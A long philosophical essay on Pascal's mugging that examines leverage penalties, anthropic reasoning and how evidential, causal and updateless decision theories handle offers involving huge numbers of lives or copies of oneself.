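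A commenter on *Pascal's Muggle* illustrates this with a lottery on a planet of 3↑↑↑3 people. Catherine wins, and a lottery official asks to take her ID card for verification. As a prank, one person in every 3↑↑3 dresses as an official and runs off with people's cards. The prize is 3↑↑3 times as good as losing the card is bad. There is one real official and there are 3↑↑↑3 ÷ 3↑↑3 pranksters, so Catherine should keep her card. On a planet with a trillion people and one prankster per million, there would be a million pranksters, so the prize would have to be worth more than a million ID cards to justify handing over the card.

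The commenter concludes that the mugger's credibility depends only on the ratio of officials to pranksters, with no separate penalty for being in a special location. A hard-to-forge badge would improve the ratio. But with 3↑↑↑3 people on the planet, any badge a human could check would still have far too many forgers.

Duplicating the whole planet doesn't change this ratio. The ratio depends on how common deception is among people with your experience, and the effect differs between the two worlds of the running example.

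Suppose that in the honest world, one in 10^20 of the people who need saving hallucinates the offer. There are then 10^80 hallucinators for every person with a real offer, so if you are in that world, your chance of having a real offer is about 10^-80. But your experience is 10^80 times more common there than before, which makes it 10^80 times better evidence for the honest world. The two factors cancel, so the expected gain is still 10^-9 of a life.

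The rate of deception in the trick world matters. If everyone there got a fraudulent offer, instead of one person in 1,000, your own offer would be a thousand times weaker as evidence of honesty, and the expected gain would fall to 10^-12. The number of deceived copies, M, still cancels as long as you count only the cost of your own payment.

### Duplicates that arrive later

All of this assumes that you spread your confidence evenly over everyone who has your evidence. Schwarz (2025), in *Dynamic Rationality and Disproportionate Belief*, argues that you sometimes shouldn't. Suppose you start building a duplicate of your brain in a vat on Monday, and on Friday you activate it with the same experiences and apparent memories as yours. An even division would leave you 50% confident on Friday that you are the brain in the vat. Schwarz thinks you should stay confident that you are the original,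 because you knew on Monday what was going to happen and have since learned nothing that counts against your being the original.

He supports this with a pair of bets in which your whole body and surroundings are duplicated. On Monday you pay 90 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if you once went to school. By Saturday you are unsure whether you are the new duplicate, so you pay 40 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if you didn't. Exactly one ticket pays out, so you are certain to lose 30 cents. An even division would also make self-deception easy. Someone with a worrying lump in the neck could have 100 duplicates made, all with benign lumps, and become confident that the lump is harmless.

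If Schwarz is right, a mugger can't weaken your confidence that you are the original by making a million deceived copies of you now. Nor could the mugger persuade you by making a million copies who really can save a googol people. But the argument protects only confidence you already had. It doesn't help with copies that have existed as long as you have, because you could never rule out being one of them. And any duplicate that reasons as Schwarz recommends will mistakenly be just as confident that it is the original.

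### Paying without believing

You may be almost certain that the offer is a fraud and still have reason to pay. Yudkowsky noticed that a Muggle who updates on the evidence no longer ignores the hole in the sky. Suppose that this morning you would have given less than a one-in-a-billion chance to seeing such a thing. If it has a likelihood ratio of a billion to one in the mugger's favour, the probability of saving N people rises from 1/N to 10^9/N, and the expected number of lives saved is

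(10^9 ÷ N) × N = 10^9.

N cancels again, so the mugger gains nothing by changing 3↑↑↑3 to 3↑↑↑4, but stronger evidence raises the value of the offer in exact proportion to its strength.

Yudkowsky's figure of a billion lives leaves out the complexity penalty. With that penalty included, as in the running example, the same evidence raises the odds that the offer is honest from 10^-109 to only 10^-100. Yet it raises the expected gain from 10^-9 of a life to one life, which is a thousand times the cost of paying. Any evidence stronger than a million to one would be enough to justify paying.

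The gain can't keep growing forever, because a dishonest Matrix Lord could open the sky too. Suppose a world with such a being has the same prior weight as the honest world, 10^-12, and one person in 1,000 there gets the offer along with the display. However spectacular the evidence, the odds of the honest world against this one remain

(10^-12 × 10^-100) ÷ (10^-12 × 10^-3) = 10^-97,

so the expected gain never exceeds 1,000 lives. That is still far more than the payment costs. To make refusal correct after an overwhelming display, the dishonest Matrix Lord would have to be more than a million times as probable beforehand as the honest one.

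### Revising the prior

Yudkowsky found this reasoning "a bit suspicious". He was nervous about someone who hands over five dollars while claiming that it has about a 10^9/3↑↑↑3 chance of doing any good. If he himself saw the sky open, he would conclude that his prior had been wrong.

His reason is that people can't work out all the consequences of their own assumptions. If you give a theorem a 50% chance of following from certain axioms, and then someone shows you a lemma that makes the proof obvious, you raise your estimate because you understand the axioms better, even though they haven't changed. If you give something a probability of 10^-100 and then see evidence of 10^10 to 1 in its favour, you should likewise ask whether the evidence is weaker than it looks and whether 10^-100 was ever a sensible figure, rather than simply settle on 10^-90. Someone with well-calibrated priors would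 expect to wait about ten billion days to see evidence that strong by chance.

The mugger can reply that if you would believe the story after seeing the sky open, and no evidence can be stronger than 10^(10^26) to 1, then you must already give the story a probability of at least about 1 in 10^(10^26). With 3↑↑↑3 lives at stake, that probability is high enough that you should pay now, before the sky opens. Yudkowsky still refuses to pay, and admits that this makes him logically incoherent. He thinks a reasoner with limited computing power may revise a prior after seeing evidence without having to revise it after only imagining that evidence.

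This is a reasonable description of how people respond to a shock, but it again lets a mugger who has opened the sky justify any demand by naming a large enough N. If the revised probability is 1 in 1,000, the expected number of lives saved is N ÷ 1,000, which rises with N. Yudkowsky concedes that the procedure is underspecified. It would need a rule for how far to revise the probability, and a rule that depends on N would bring back the leverage penalty.

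### Why not to reward a large number

A blogger who replied to Yudkowsky in 2017 also refuses at first and pays once the sky opens, but does so because of the incentives that paying creates. Robbers carry guns because people give money to robbers who have them. Likewise, if people gave money to anyone who named a big enough number, more strangers would name big numbers. Opening the sky would cost a swindler far more than the five dollars gained, so paying after such a display doesn't encourage swindlers. The blogger keeps the part of the leverage penalty that stops people from profiting by naming a bigger number, and leaves the rest to ordinary updating.

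One commenter objected that the harm done by extra swindlers is tiny next to a googolplex lives. Unless the mugger's story is already extraordinarily improbable, even a minute chance that it is true outweighs any amount of money lost to swindlers. The blogger answered that people in other worlds reason the same way, and they can't all be the one who saves a googolplex others. This is the counting argument again, so the point about incentives seems to need the leverage penalty too.

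Hiller and Hasan offer a reply that doesn't depend on incentives. They begin by showing how a penalty of this general kind can fail. Their Pascal says that the chance of receiving a promised x days of bliss is

1 ÷ (10^6 × (x + 1,000)),

so no single promise is worth more than a millionth of a day. He also guesses that the chance of the mugger promising exactly x days is 1/2^x. The mugger then announces that whenever he promises x days, 2^x colleagues are silently promising the same. The 2^x colleagues cancel the 1/2^x, so each possible x adds x ÷ (10^6 × (x + 1,000)) to the expected value. For large x this is about a millionth of a day, and there are infinitely many values of x, so the total is infinite. Dividing it by 10^18 to allow for doubt about the colleagues makes no difference. Pascal's mistake is to base the penalty on what each mugger promises. If he based it on the total from all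 the muggers together, the expected value would stay below a millionth of a day.

Hiller and Hasan's own solution is the "many muggers" reply, which they model on the objection that Pascal's wager ignores all the other possible gods. Perhaps one of the colleagues will give Pascal 1,000 quadrillion days of bliss precisely because he turned the mugger down. That is outlandish, but Pascal has no reason to think it less likely than the mugger's story. The mugger mentions only the remote rewards for paying, not the equally remote rewards for refusing. If the two sets of rewards match, Pascal can ignore both.

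Yudkowsky objected to this kind of cancellation because the two sides won't balance exactly. Hiller and Hasan answer that Pascal, from his own position, has no reason to favour either set. This is plausible while the mugger has only a story. Once the sky opens, Pascal has a reason to favour one set, and Hiller and Hasan accept that if the sets don't match, perhaps he should take the offer. In that case, their reply puts no limit on how much he should pay.

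### Disbelief as a starting assumption

Some people defend the extreme prior, saying that you should adopt the leverage penalty before seeing any evidence and give infinite effects zero probability. Critics call this view dogmatic. It looks like wishful thinking, since it means choosing beliefs for their convenient consequences.

One defender compares scepticism about huge effects to Occam's razor, the preference for simpler hypotheses. Suppose a coin has landed heads 99 times in a row. If you started out thinking every sequence of 100 tosses was equally likely, you should still give heads a 50% chance on the next toss. You can learn from the 99 heads only if you already favoured simple patterns, and you can't justify that preference by experience without arguing in a circle. Everybody adopts it anyway, because nobody could learn or plan without it. The defender thinks we can likewise adopt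 scepticism about huge effects because it is useful, even if experience can't justify it. A commenter replied that usefulness is a weak justification, because a razor with one arbitrary exception would be almost as useful.

The comparison also fails when we consider evidence. Someone who gives a 1,000-bit hypothesis a prior of 2^-1000 can still come to believe it after seeing 1,000 bits of evidence. But no human could gather enough evidence to believe in an effect on a googolplex people, however good the equations were.

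It might be better to ignore certain possibilities only until there is a serious reason to consider them. *Thresholds for Pascal's Mugging?*, a forum post from October 2025, notes that there has been comparatively little discussion of where to draw the line. Ignoring everything below a fixed probability would rule out sensible long shots. In *Waging War on Pascal's Mugger*, Kaczmarek imagines a warlord who, in return for your pocket change, will release medicine for millions of children if it snows in Los Angeles at dawn a week from now. Kaczmarek would take that bet but turn down a stranger who promised to save a quadrillion people by magic, even if the two offers had the same expected value.

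Kaczmarek calls an outcome outlandish if it happens only in models of the world that together get a tiny share of your confidence, and he says you may ignore such outcomes when you decide what to do. Snow in Los Angeles is unlikely but not outlandish, because it fits models you already believe. The rule lets you take the physicist seriously, because equations that fit petabytes of data soon belong to a model worth believing. It also lets the mugger become credible, since Kaczmarek says he would have to scrap his understanding of the world if he saw someone rescue people by magic. But the rule only determines when to start taking the offer seriously. After that, without a leverage penalty, the offer's value still grows with the number of lives the mugger promises to save.

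## The case that correlated choices defeat the penalty

In the case for the penalty, the ratio of gain to cost stayed at 10^-6 for any number of copies because you counted only the lives that your own five dollars would save. An evidential decision theorist also counts the lives saved by copies whose choices are correlated with yours. *On infinite ethics* gives an example in which you can donate $5,000 to save a life or spend it on a family holiday, and the universe contains infinitely many people very much like you who face very similar choices. Your donating is strong evidence that they donate too, so evidential decision theory treats your donation as saving infinitely many lives. The same reasoning applies to a finite number of copies facing muggers, and it undoes the cancellation that the leverage penalty relies on.

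### Counting every copy's payment

Under self-sampling, your chance of getting the offer in the honest world is 1 ÷ (s + 1), however many copies of you live there. A causal reasoner multiplies this chance by the s lives that one payment saves, and gets about 1. An evidential reasoner notes that if you pay, all m copies pay, and that together they save m × s lives. The expected gain within the honest world is then

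1 ÷ (s + 1) × m × s ≈ m.

The cost grows as well, because in the trick world your payment goes together with M wasted payments, each worth a thousandth of a life. The odds of honesty after you get the offer are still 10^-109, so the ratio of gain to cost is

(10^-109 × m × 10^100) ÷ (M × 10^-3) = 10^-6 × m/M.

If both worlds have the same number of copies of you, the ratio is 10^-6 and you should refuse, as before. But if the honest world has more than a million times as many copies as the trick world, the ratio exceeds 1 and you should pay. For instance, with a billion copies in the honest world and one in the trick world, paying is worth a thousand times what it costs.

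The argument for the penalty assumed that total leverage equals the total amount people receive, which holds only if each benefit is counted once. Here each of the m copies takes credit for all m × s lives, so each life is counted m times and the credits add up to m² × s, although only m × s people are saved. In the earlier world of ten people, one person could save the other nine, and duplicating that world a thousand times left the average leverage at 0.9. If each of the thousand rescuers takes credit for all 9,000 rescues, the average is 900.

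An evidentialist can accept that the sum of these credits is meaningless, because the decision doesn't depend on it. You want to know how many more people to expect to live if you pay than if you don't. Given that the mugger is honest and your copies choose as you do, the answer is m × s, and this is correct for each copy separately.

The ratio doesn't contain s, so the mugger still gains nothing by promising to save more people per payment. The mugger can now gain by claiming more copies, as in "I am making this same offer to 3↑↑↑3 duplicates of you." Each extra duplicate comes with its own dependents, so it doesn't make the offer any rarer, and 3↑↑↑3 takes few bits to describe. If the mugger promised to save just one person per payment, half the people in the honest world would have the offer, and the expected gain there would still be m/2 lives.

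Two things limit this result. M may also be huge, perhaps as large as the honest world's population, since a world without honest muggers can have just as many people. And the calculation uses self-sampling, because an evidentialist who used self-indication would count the same copies twice. *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* (2017) demonstrates this error with a coin-toss game.

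### The trickster who simulates the universe

One objection to the leverage penalty, raised in an early LessWrong thread about an offer of this kind, was that the mugger could claim that all the people at stake are making exactly the same choice.

Another commenter turned this into an offer in which a trickster promises to simulate our universe up to the present moment "a gazillion times" and to make life very good for the simulated people from then on. The commenter thought that in that case it doesn't matter how surprising it is to be the one with the power, since everybody at stake is in your position.

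The offer as stated doesn't specify whose answer counts. Suppose the trickster runs a googol simulations up to the moment of the offer, and the answer affects only what happens after that. Suppose the reward is worth one life to the copy of you in each simulation. You can't tell whether you are the original or one of the googol copies.

| | Chance that it applies to you | Lives you count if it does | Expected lives |
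|---|---|---|---|
| Only the original's answer counts | about 10^-100 | 10^100 | about 1 |
| Each copy's answer governs its own simulation | almost 1 | 1 | about 1 |
| All copies answer alike, and you count all the results | 1 | 10^100 | 10^100 |

If only the original's answer counts, and you judge your answer by what it causes, the leverage penalty applies in full. Every copy hears the same offer, so your experience is not unusual, but you are very unlikely to be the original. If each copy controls its own simulation, the commenter is right that having power is no surprise, but each copy has power over only one life. Either way, you can expect your own answer to save about one life, before accounting for any doubt about the trickster.

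Only the joint credit in the last row changes the result, so giving everybody the same offer isn't enough to defeat the penalty. Joint credit changes the result no matter whose answer counts. Even if the trickster listens only to the original, you can infer the original's answer from your own, because the original reasons as you do.

In the running example, suppose one person in 1,000 gets the offer in both the trickster's universe and the trick world. Hearing the offer is then no evidence of which one you are in, and the odds of honesty stay at 10^-12. A causal reasoner expects to gain 10^-12 of a life at a cost of 10^-3 of a life, a ratio of 10^-9, and refuses. An evidential reasoner expects to gain 10^88 lives at a cost of M × 10^-3 lives, where M is the number of copies in the trick world. That ratio is 10^91 ÷ M, so the evidential reasoner pays unless M exceeds 10^91.

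### Copies as a single agent

The idea that you should choose for your copies as well as for yourself is older than its use against the leverage penalty. Writers usually introduce it with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both would do better if both cooperated. If your opponent is a near-copy of you, your cooperating is evidence that the opponent cooperates too. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter called this reasoning superrationality. Oesterheld, in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, combines it with the physics of large universes to argue that taking the values of distant civilisations into account makes it more likely that some of their inhabitants do the same for you.

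*Infinite Ethics* (Bostrom 2011) reaches a similar idea from a different problem. If the universe already contains infinite amounts of happiness and suffering, nothing one person does can change the totals, so a theory that ranks acts by their effect on the total seems to make every act equally good. One remedy Bostrom considers, "class action", treats all the physical copies of you in the universe as one scattered agent, written "YOU". You can rescue only one drowning child, but if each part of YOU rescues one, the density of wellbeing in the universe goes up. Bostrom notes that evidential decision theory supports this view, since what one part of YOU decides is evidence about what the other parts decide.

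Class action also raises the stakes of ordinary acts. Bostrom hoped that this would make far-fetched possibilities less of a worry. Rescuing a child is linked to infinitely many other rescues, and this link is much stronger than any speculative link between your present acts and, say, a future civilisation with infinite powers. The everyday reasons would outweigh the exotic ones. But he adds that this advantage disappears if some possibilities involve higher-order infinities. The same problem arises in the finite mugging. Your copies' everyday uses of five dollars also add up, which is why M appears in the ratio, but the mugger can try to outweigh them by naming a larger m.

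The blogger who would pay only after the sky opened treats correlated choices as a reason to refuse. *Reply To (Eliezer Yudkowsky): Pascal's Muggle Infinitesimal Priors and Strong Evidence* suggests that your way of deciding extends to the worlds the Matrix Lords came from. If their ancestors had spent the industrial age mugging each other with lies about Matrix Lords, the Lords would probably never have built a Matrix. That harm is hard to quantify, but an evidentialist who counts distant benefits has no grounds for ignoring it.

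### An updateless agent

An evidentialist who uses self-sampling keeps part of the penalty, because they treat getting the offer as strong evidence for the trick world. Joint credit then has to offset the remaining penalty. An updateless agent never treats the offer as evidence for the trick world.

cousin_it (2010), in *Another attempt to explain UDT*, describes such an agent as acting for all its copies at once, until something tells it which one it is. The weights it gives to the possible universes never change.

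In the running example, the policy of paying saves m × 10^100 lives in a world with a weight of 10^-12, and it costs M × 10^-3 lives in a world with a weight of 1. If every life counts in full, the ratio is

(10^-12 × m × 10^100) ÷ (M × 10^-3) = 10^91 × m/M.

With one copy in each world, the ratio is 10^91, the same as without the leverage penalty. The penalty came from asking how likely you are to be the one person with the power, and an updateless agent doesn't ask that. The mugger therefore doesn't need to mention duplicates. Promising more lives per payment also works again, because the ratio once more depends on s, so replacing the googol with a googolplex increases the ratio by the same factor.

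Evidence still matters to such an agent because it determines which universes the agent's decision can affect. As cousin_it explains, your decision can't affect universes whose copies of you know something different, so those universes add the same amount to every option and can be ignored. If the sky opens, the trick worlds in which no copy of you sees it open stop counting against paying. Before it opens, all the trick worlds count, and refusing is correct only if M is more than 10^91 times m.

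The result also depends on what the agent values. If it cares about how well people do on average, the same policy looks much worse. In the honest world, paying saves about one life per inhabitant. In the trick world, one inhabitant in 1,000 loses a thousandth of a life, an average loss of 10^-6. The ratio is then

(10^-12 × 1) ÷ 10^-6 = 10^-6,

the same as for a causal reasoner who uses self-sampling, and m, M and s have all dropped out. Armstrong draws the general lesson in *Anthropic decision theory* (2011): once agents choose by policy, whether they behave like self-samplers or like users of self-indication depends on how the copies value each other's goals. So an updateless agent can still refuse, but it needs a reason in its values, since its probabilities no longer provide one.

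### The causalist reply

Bostrom concedes that causal decision theorists will be "unmoved" by the evidential argument for class action. Your payment doesn't make anyone else pay, and your copies would act the same way even if, by some fluke, you alone did something different. On this view, the m × s lives are good news that comes with paying, and you shouldn't pay just to receive good news.

A standard example supports the causalists. Suppose smoking doesn't cause cancer, but a certain lesion causes both cancer and a tendency to smoke. Susan likes smoking. Her smoking seems to be evidence that she has the lesion, but giving up wouldn't remove it, so most people agree that she may as well smoke. Evidentialists usually answer with the "tickle defence". By the time Susan decides, she has noticed her desire to smoke, so smoking gives her no further evidence about the lesion.

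This defence could backfire in the case of copies. If noticing your inclination to pay already tells you what your copies are inclined to do, perhaps paying adds no further evidence, and there is no joint credit to take. Wilkinson (2022), in *Can an evidentialist be risk-averse?*, replies that agents like you resemble you both in their desires and in how they respond to them, and you learn how they respond only when you see what you do. This seems right for exact copies, since you learn their answer only when you settle on your own.

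Evidentialists also have examples in which causal reasoning looks foolish. *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds*, a set of answers to common objections to cooperating with distant agents, borrows one from the philosopher Arif Ahmed. Somebody offers you a choice of two bets on whether the past causes you to take the second bet. The first wins $10 if it does and loses $1 if it doesn't. The second wins $1 if it does and loses $10 if it doesn't. You can't change the past, and the first bet does better either way, so a causal reasoner takes it. But if you take the first bet, the past didn't cause you to take the second, so you lose a dollar, whereas anyone who takes the second bet wins a dollar.

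The dispute is far from settled, and causal decision theory has considerable academic support. For a committed causalist who uses self-sampling, the mugging fails because the ratio is 10^-6 whatever the mugger says about copies. But few people can be completely certain of a decision theory.

### The Evidentialist's Wager

In *The Evidentialist's Wager*, MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues argue that an altruist who thinks causal decision theory is probably right should still usually act as evidential decision theory recommends. Their main example is a moral version of Newcomb's problem, in which you can take both boxes or only box B. Box A contains one dose of a cure for a fatal disease. Box B contains ten doses if a predictor who is right 99% of the time expected you to take only box B, and is empty otherwise.

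A causal reasoner takes both boxes, because they are already filled and the extra dose saves one more life. An evidential reasoner expects to save 0.99 × 10 = 9.9 lives by taking only box B, and 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 11 = 1.1 lives by taking both. The evidential stakes are therefore 8.8 lives, and the causal stakes are one life. If you give evidential decision theory only a 1% chance of being correct and weight each theory's stakes by your confidence in it, the causal stakes come to 0.99 of a life and the evidential stakes to 0.088, which favors taking both boxes. The evidential stakes would have to be more than 11.25 times as large to reverse this.

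Correlated agents can raise the stakes according to evidential decision theory, because your choice is evidence about theirs, while leaving the causal stakes unchanged. If taking only box B raises each agent's chance of doing the same by one percentage point, 1,025 agents are enough. MacAskill and colleagues think the real number could be far larger, since the future may contain 10^16 human lives on Earth alone.

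The same hedge can be applied to the mugging. By causal reckoning, paying gains 10^-9 of a life and costs 10^-3. By evidential reckoning, it gains m × 10^-9 and costs M × 10^-3. With 99% confidence in the causal theory and 1% in the evidential one, paying comes out ahead when

m > 10^6 × (M + 99).

If M is 1, the mugger needs a hundred million copies instead of a million. Even with a one-in-a-billion credence in evidential decision theory, about 10^15 copies would be enough. A mugger who talks about 3↑↑↑3 copies therefore needs you to have only a small doubt about causal decision theory.

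MacAskill and colleagues call it an open question whether you ought to hedge like this, and they set out two difficulties. First, you might also be unsure about the theory of how to hedge, then about the theory for handling that uncertainty, and so on without end. Second, it is unclear in what sense you ought to hedge. Someone who is unsure about morality can say that hedging between moral theories is rational, but decision theories are already theories about what is rational.

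The hedge also looks much like a Pascal's mugging itself, with a philosophical theory in place of the stranger. *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds* accepts this objection from someone who is nearly certain of causal decision theory, but denies that such certainty is justified. Limiting the objection this way seems fair. If you refuse muggers because a remote possibility shouldn't control your choices, you can refuse the hedge for the same reason, but only if you consider evidential decision theory a remote possibility.

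### Agents who are not quite copies

Copies choose exactly as you do by definition, but most agents who resemble you will match your choice less reliably. Suppose that your paying raises the chance that each of the others pays by c. It then raises the expected number of payments by 1 + c × (m − 1) in the honest world and by 1 + c × (M − 1) in the trick world. If there are many such agents in both worlds, c cancels and the ratio is still about 10^-6 × m/M. If you are alone in the trick world, a c of 1% means that the mugger needs about a hundred million agents in the honest world instead of a million exact copies, but with that many the outcome is the same.

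Anti-correlated agents, who tend to do the opposite of what you do, could change this result. If they were as numerous as the correlated agents and as closely tied to your choice, your paying would be no evidence about how many others pay. MacAskill and colleagues think an exact balance would be a striking coincidence. They also think correlated agents are probably the majority, because you know that one agent, yourself, reasons as you do, and you have no particular reason to think you are unusual. Wilkinson makes much the same inference. If anti-correlated agents were the majority, an evidentialist would have a strong reason to refuse the mugger, because refusing would be evidence that more of the others pay.

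There may also be agents who reason as you do but want the opposite. MacAskill and colleagues imagine an evil twin who faces the same kind of choice as you with half the money at stake, and gives the proceeds to an "anti-charity" that cancels your donation dollar for dollar. Because the twin's choice always matches yours, the evidential stakes fall from $9,600 to $4,800. A critic of the wager objects that nobody knows whether agents with our values outnumber agents with opposite ones, so your choice gives you no net evidence of good or harm. This objection is serious when the correlated agents are aliens or artificial minds, but weaker when they are the mugger's copies of you, who have your memories and presumably your values.

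Situations that resemble yours without being identical cause a different problem. *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* describes a game in which always playing left has an expected payout of 2 and always playing right has one of 4/3. An evidential reasoner who uses self-sampling can still choose wrongly, because each choice is evidence about what the same person does in another, very similar situation. In a mugging, your answer might likewise be evidence about how you would answer a stranger with a slightly different story. The ratio of m to M would then leave out some of what an evidentialist has to count.

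### Independent chances and shared chances

Some people would refuse the mugger even without a leverage penalty, because they consider a chance of 10^-12 too small to bother with. Wilkinson's argument makes this position hard to combine with evidential decision theory.

His argument begins with risk aversion. Suppose you can either save one person from drowning for certain or spin a roulette wheel that has one chance in 37 of saving 38 people. The gamble saves slightly more people on average, but many would choose the certain rescue. Somebody who values an outcome by the square root of the number of lives saved would too, because the certain rescue is then worth 1 and the gamble about 0.17. But if you repeat the same choice 1,000 times and add up the lives saved before taking the square root, the gamble comes out slightly ahead. Over many independent repetitions, the average result gets closer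 to the expected value, so there is less risk to avoid.

For an evidentialist, every moral decision is a repeated one, because each choice is evidence of how a great many similar agents choose, and the results of their choices matter just as much. Wilkinson concludes that with a large finite number of such agents, many risk-averse evidentialists will make the same choices as a risk-neutral one. With infinitely many agents, as several leading cosmological theories imply, he argues that all risk-averse evidentialists will.

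The argument also applies to rules that ignore sufficiently small probabilities. Such a rule could avoid the argument by ignoring the possibility that the universe is infinite. But Wilkinson thinks this possibility may warrant a probability above 0.5, and a rule that ignored anything so likely would have bizarre implications in other cases.

All this depends on the chances being at least partly independent. Suppose 10^15 copies of you each accept an offer that has a 10^-12 chance of being honest. The expected number of honest offers is 10^15 × 10^-12 = 1,000, but two very different situations fit that description:

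| | What happens if all the copies pay | Chance that nobody succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Each offer is honest or not independently of the others | about 1,000 copies succeed, give or take a few dozen | about 10^-434 |
| One shared fact makes all the offers honest or all of them fraudulent | all 10^15 copies succeed, or none do | 1 − 10^-12 |

If the chances are independent, a rule that ignores chances below one in a billion leads each copy to dismiss its own offer, even though some copies will almost certainly succeed. For an evidentialist who counts every copy's result, the chance of doing good is not tiny. If one shared fact determines every copy's result, the chance that any copy succeeds is still 10^-12, however many pay, and the rule applies as it would to one person. The expected number of successes is the same in both cases, so someone who maximises expected value treats them alike.

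*Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds* quotes Oesterheld's illustration of the independent case. A box contains a million balls, and each draw has an independent one-in-1,000 chance of producing a blue ball. Any given draw probably won't be blue, but you can be confident that the box contains quite a few blue balls. The article uses this to argue that having a small chance of influencing each of many distant agents isn't a Pascal's mugging. It would be one if you probably influenced none of them and had a slight chance of influencing them all.

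Wilkinson allows for some dependence between the results. The average still approaches the expected value if the variance is limited and the results become less and less dependent as the agents get farther apart in space and time. He finds this plausible for ordinary decisions, since the outcome of your rescue attempt has little bearing on the outcome of one in a distant galaxy. A mugging can easily break the second condition. In the running example, every copy in the honest world meets an honest mugger and every copy in the trick world meets a fraud, so even copies at opposite ends of the universe have perfectly correlated results. Adding more copies never brings the average closer to the expected value. Wilkinson's argument therefore gives a risk-averse evidentialist no reason to pay in this example, even though joint credit has removed the leverage penalty.

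Real doubts about a mugger probably combine doubts that apply to every mugger with doubts about each one separately. Perhaps there is a one-in-a-million chance that anybody can run worlds on a computer and, if so, a separate one-in-a-million chance that any given mugger is telling the truth. Each offer then has a 10^-12 chance of being honest. If 10^15 copies pay, there is a one-in-a-million chance that about a billion of them succeed, and otherwise none do. A rule that ignores any probability below one in a billion dismisses the offer if you apply it to your own payment, but not if you apply it to all the payments together. An evidentialist seems committed to applying it to all of them.

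Bostrom also argues that any such threshold low enough to include unlikely disasters such as nuclear accidents will include the possibility that the universe is infinite, which is more probable than a meltdown at any particular reactor. So an evidentialist with a sensible threshold will normally have to take seriously the possibility that they have a vast number of copies.

The mugger might try to avoid the threshold by admitting to being almost certainly a fraud and claiming only that one mugger in 10^12 is honest. With enough copies of the agent, some would then be sure to meet an honest mugger. But this claim about muggers in general is true or false for all the copies at once. If its probability is below the threshold, the number of copies makes no difference.

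## The case that counting copies as evidence defeats the penalty

An evidentialist avoids the leverage penalty by counting the results of her copies' choices along with her own. A causal decision theorist can also avoid it by switching from self-sampling to self-indication. Self-indication makes a world more probable the more people in it have your evidence, so the m copies who would hear an honest offer are a reason to think the offer is honest.

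### How the 1/N disappears

In the running example, m people in the honest world have your evidence and M people in the trick world do. Multiplying each world's prior weight by its number of copies gives odds of honesty of 10^-12 × m/M. A causal reasoner then stands to save s lives at a cost of 10^-3 of a life, so the ratio of gain to cost is

(10^-12 × m × s) ÷ (M × 10^-3) = 10^-9 × s × m/M = 10^91 × m/M.

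If m and M are equal, even at one copy each, the ratio is 10^91, the same as it would be without a leverage penalty, so you should pay. The updateless agent arrived at the same formula.

Within the honest world, your chance of being a decider is still about 1 in 10^100. The difference lies in the weight of the honest world as a whole. Suppose that nothing sets people apart until some of them get an offer. You can then apply self-indication in two steps:

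| | Honest world | Trick world |
|---|---|---|
| Prior weight | 10^-12 | 1 |
| Total population | about m × 10^100 | 1,000 × M |
| Weight before any offer | m × 10^88 | 1,000 × M |
| Share of people who get the offer | about 10^-100 | 1/1000 |
| Weight after the offer | m × 10^-12 | M |

The honest world's population raises its weight by a factor that the rarity of offers then cancels. If m equals M, then before any stranger spoke to you, your odds of living in the honest world would have been 10^85 to 1. You would most likely have been one of the people waiting for someone else to pay. Getting the offer lowers the odds to 10^-12, which is still far too high to justify refusing.

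*The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers* (Olum, 2000) uses this cancellation against the doomsday argument. About 60 billion people have lived so far, and the total might eventually reach 200 billion or 200 trillion. Under self-sampling, your early place in history is a thousand times more probable in the smaller future. But self-indication first makes the larger future a thousand times more probable, because it has a thousand times as many people you could be. The factors cancel, leaving your ordinary estimate of the risk of extinction unchanged. The leverage penalty also relies on inferring a small world from an unusual position in it, so self-indication cancels it too.

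### Why anyone would count copies as evidence

Olum considers a coin toss by God, who creates ten people if the coin lands heads and a thousand if it lands tails. In a comparable case, an experimenter tosses a coin and draws subjects at random from a very large pool, ten for heads or a thousand for tails. If you find yourself in her experiment, tails is a hundred times more likely than heads, because she was a hundred times more likely to pick you if the coin landed tails. A self-sampler who stays at 1/2 after God's coin toss is reasoning as if the experimenter had promised to include them either way. She could keep that promise to at most ten people, since she draws only ten on heads, and you have no reason to think you are in the equivalent position in God's coin toss.

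He also points to an odd jump in the self-sampler's probabilities. Suppose tails creates ten billion people and heads creates n. The self-sampler gives heads a probability of 1/2 for every n from ten billion down to one, but zero at n = 0. Under self-indication, the probability of heads is n ÷ (n + 10^10), which falls smoothly to zero as n decreases.

Another argument for self-indication uses a modified version of Armstrong's machine, on which both sides agree. This machine creates two people whichever way the coin falls, and after heads it rings a bell in the second room. Before you listen for the bell, you are equally likely to be in any of four positions. If you hear no bell, you can rule out one of them. Two of the remaining three follow tails, so heads has a probability of 1/3. Self-samplers also get 1/3, because they count the person who hears the bell among the people you might have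 been. It is hard to see why the probability of heads should rise to 1/2 if, after heads, the machine leaves the second room empty instead.

The bell case also helps show why self-sampling and self-indication disagree about the mugging. Self-sampling penalises the honest world because it has a much larger population than the trick world. If the two worlds had equal populations, self-sampling would put the odds of honesty at 10^-12 × m/M, as self-indication does.

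Self-indication also helps in the cases about animals and paperclips, where the defender of the penalty had to decide what belongs in the pool. Olum imagines a coin toss in which heads creates ten humans, while tails creates ten humans and 990 chimpanzees. You find that you are human. A self-sampler should be about 99% confident of heads if chimpanzees count as possible selves, and 50% confident if they don't. With self-indication the answer is 50% whether or not chimpanzees count, because both outcomes contain ten humans.

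### The copies in the closet

Someone who accepts these arguments is open to a second mugging, in which nobody asks for money. Suppose a friend suggests that a Graham's number of copies of you are hiding in your closet, all having your present experience. If this hypothesis takes 1,000 bits to describe, the complexity penalty gives it a probability of about 10^-301. Self-indication multiplies that by Graham's number, which makes you practically certain that the copies are there. Trusting your friend a trillion times less makes no difference, because anyone can raise the number of copies faster than you can lower the probability, just as the original mugger can raise the number of lives.

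Opening the closet and finding only coats would refute this version. But your friend can instead place the copies in hidden realms that overlap with ours, or in a civilisation that uses all its computers to simulate your present experience over and over. Self-indication favours worlds in which many people see exactly what you see, including the coats, so looking around does little to rule out these hypotheses.

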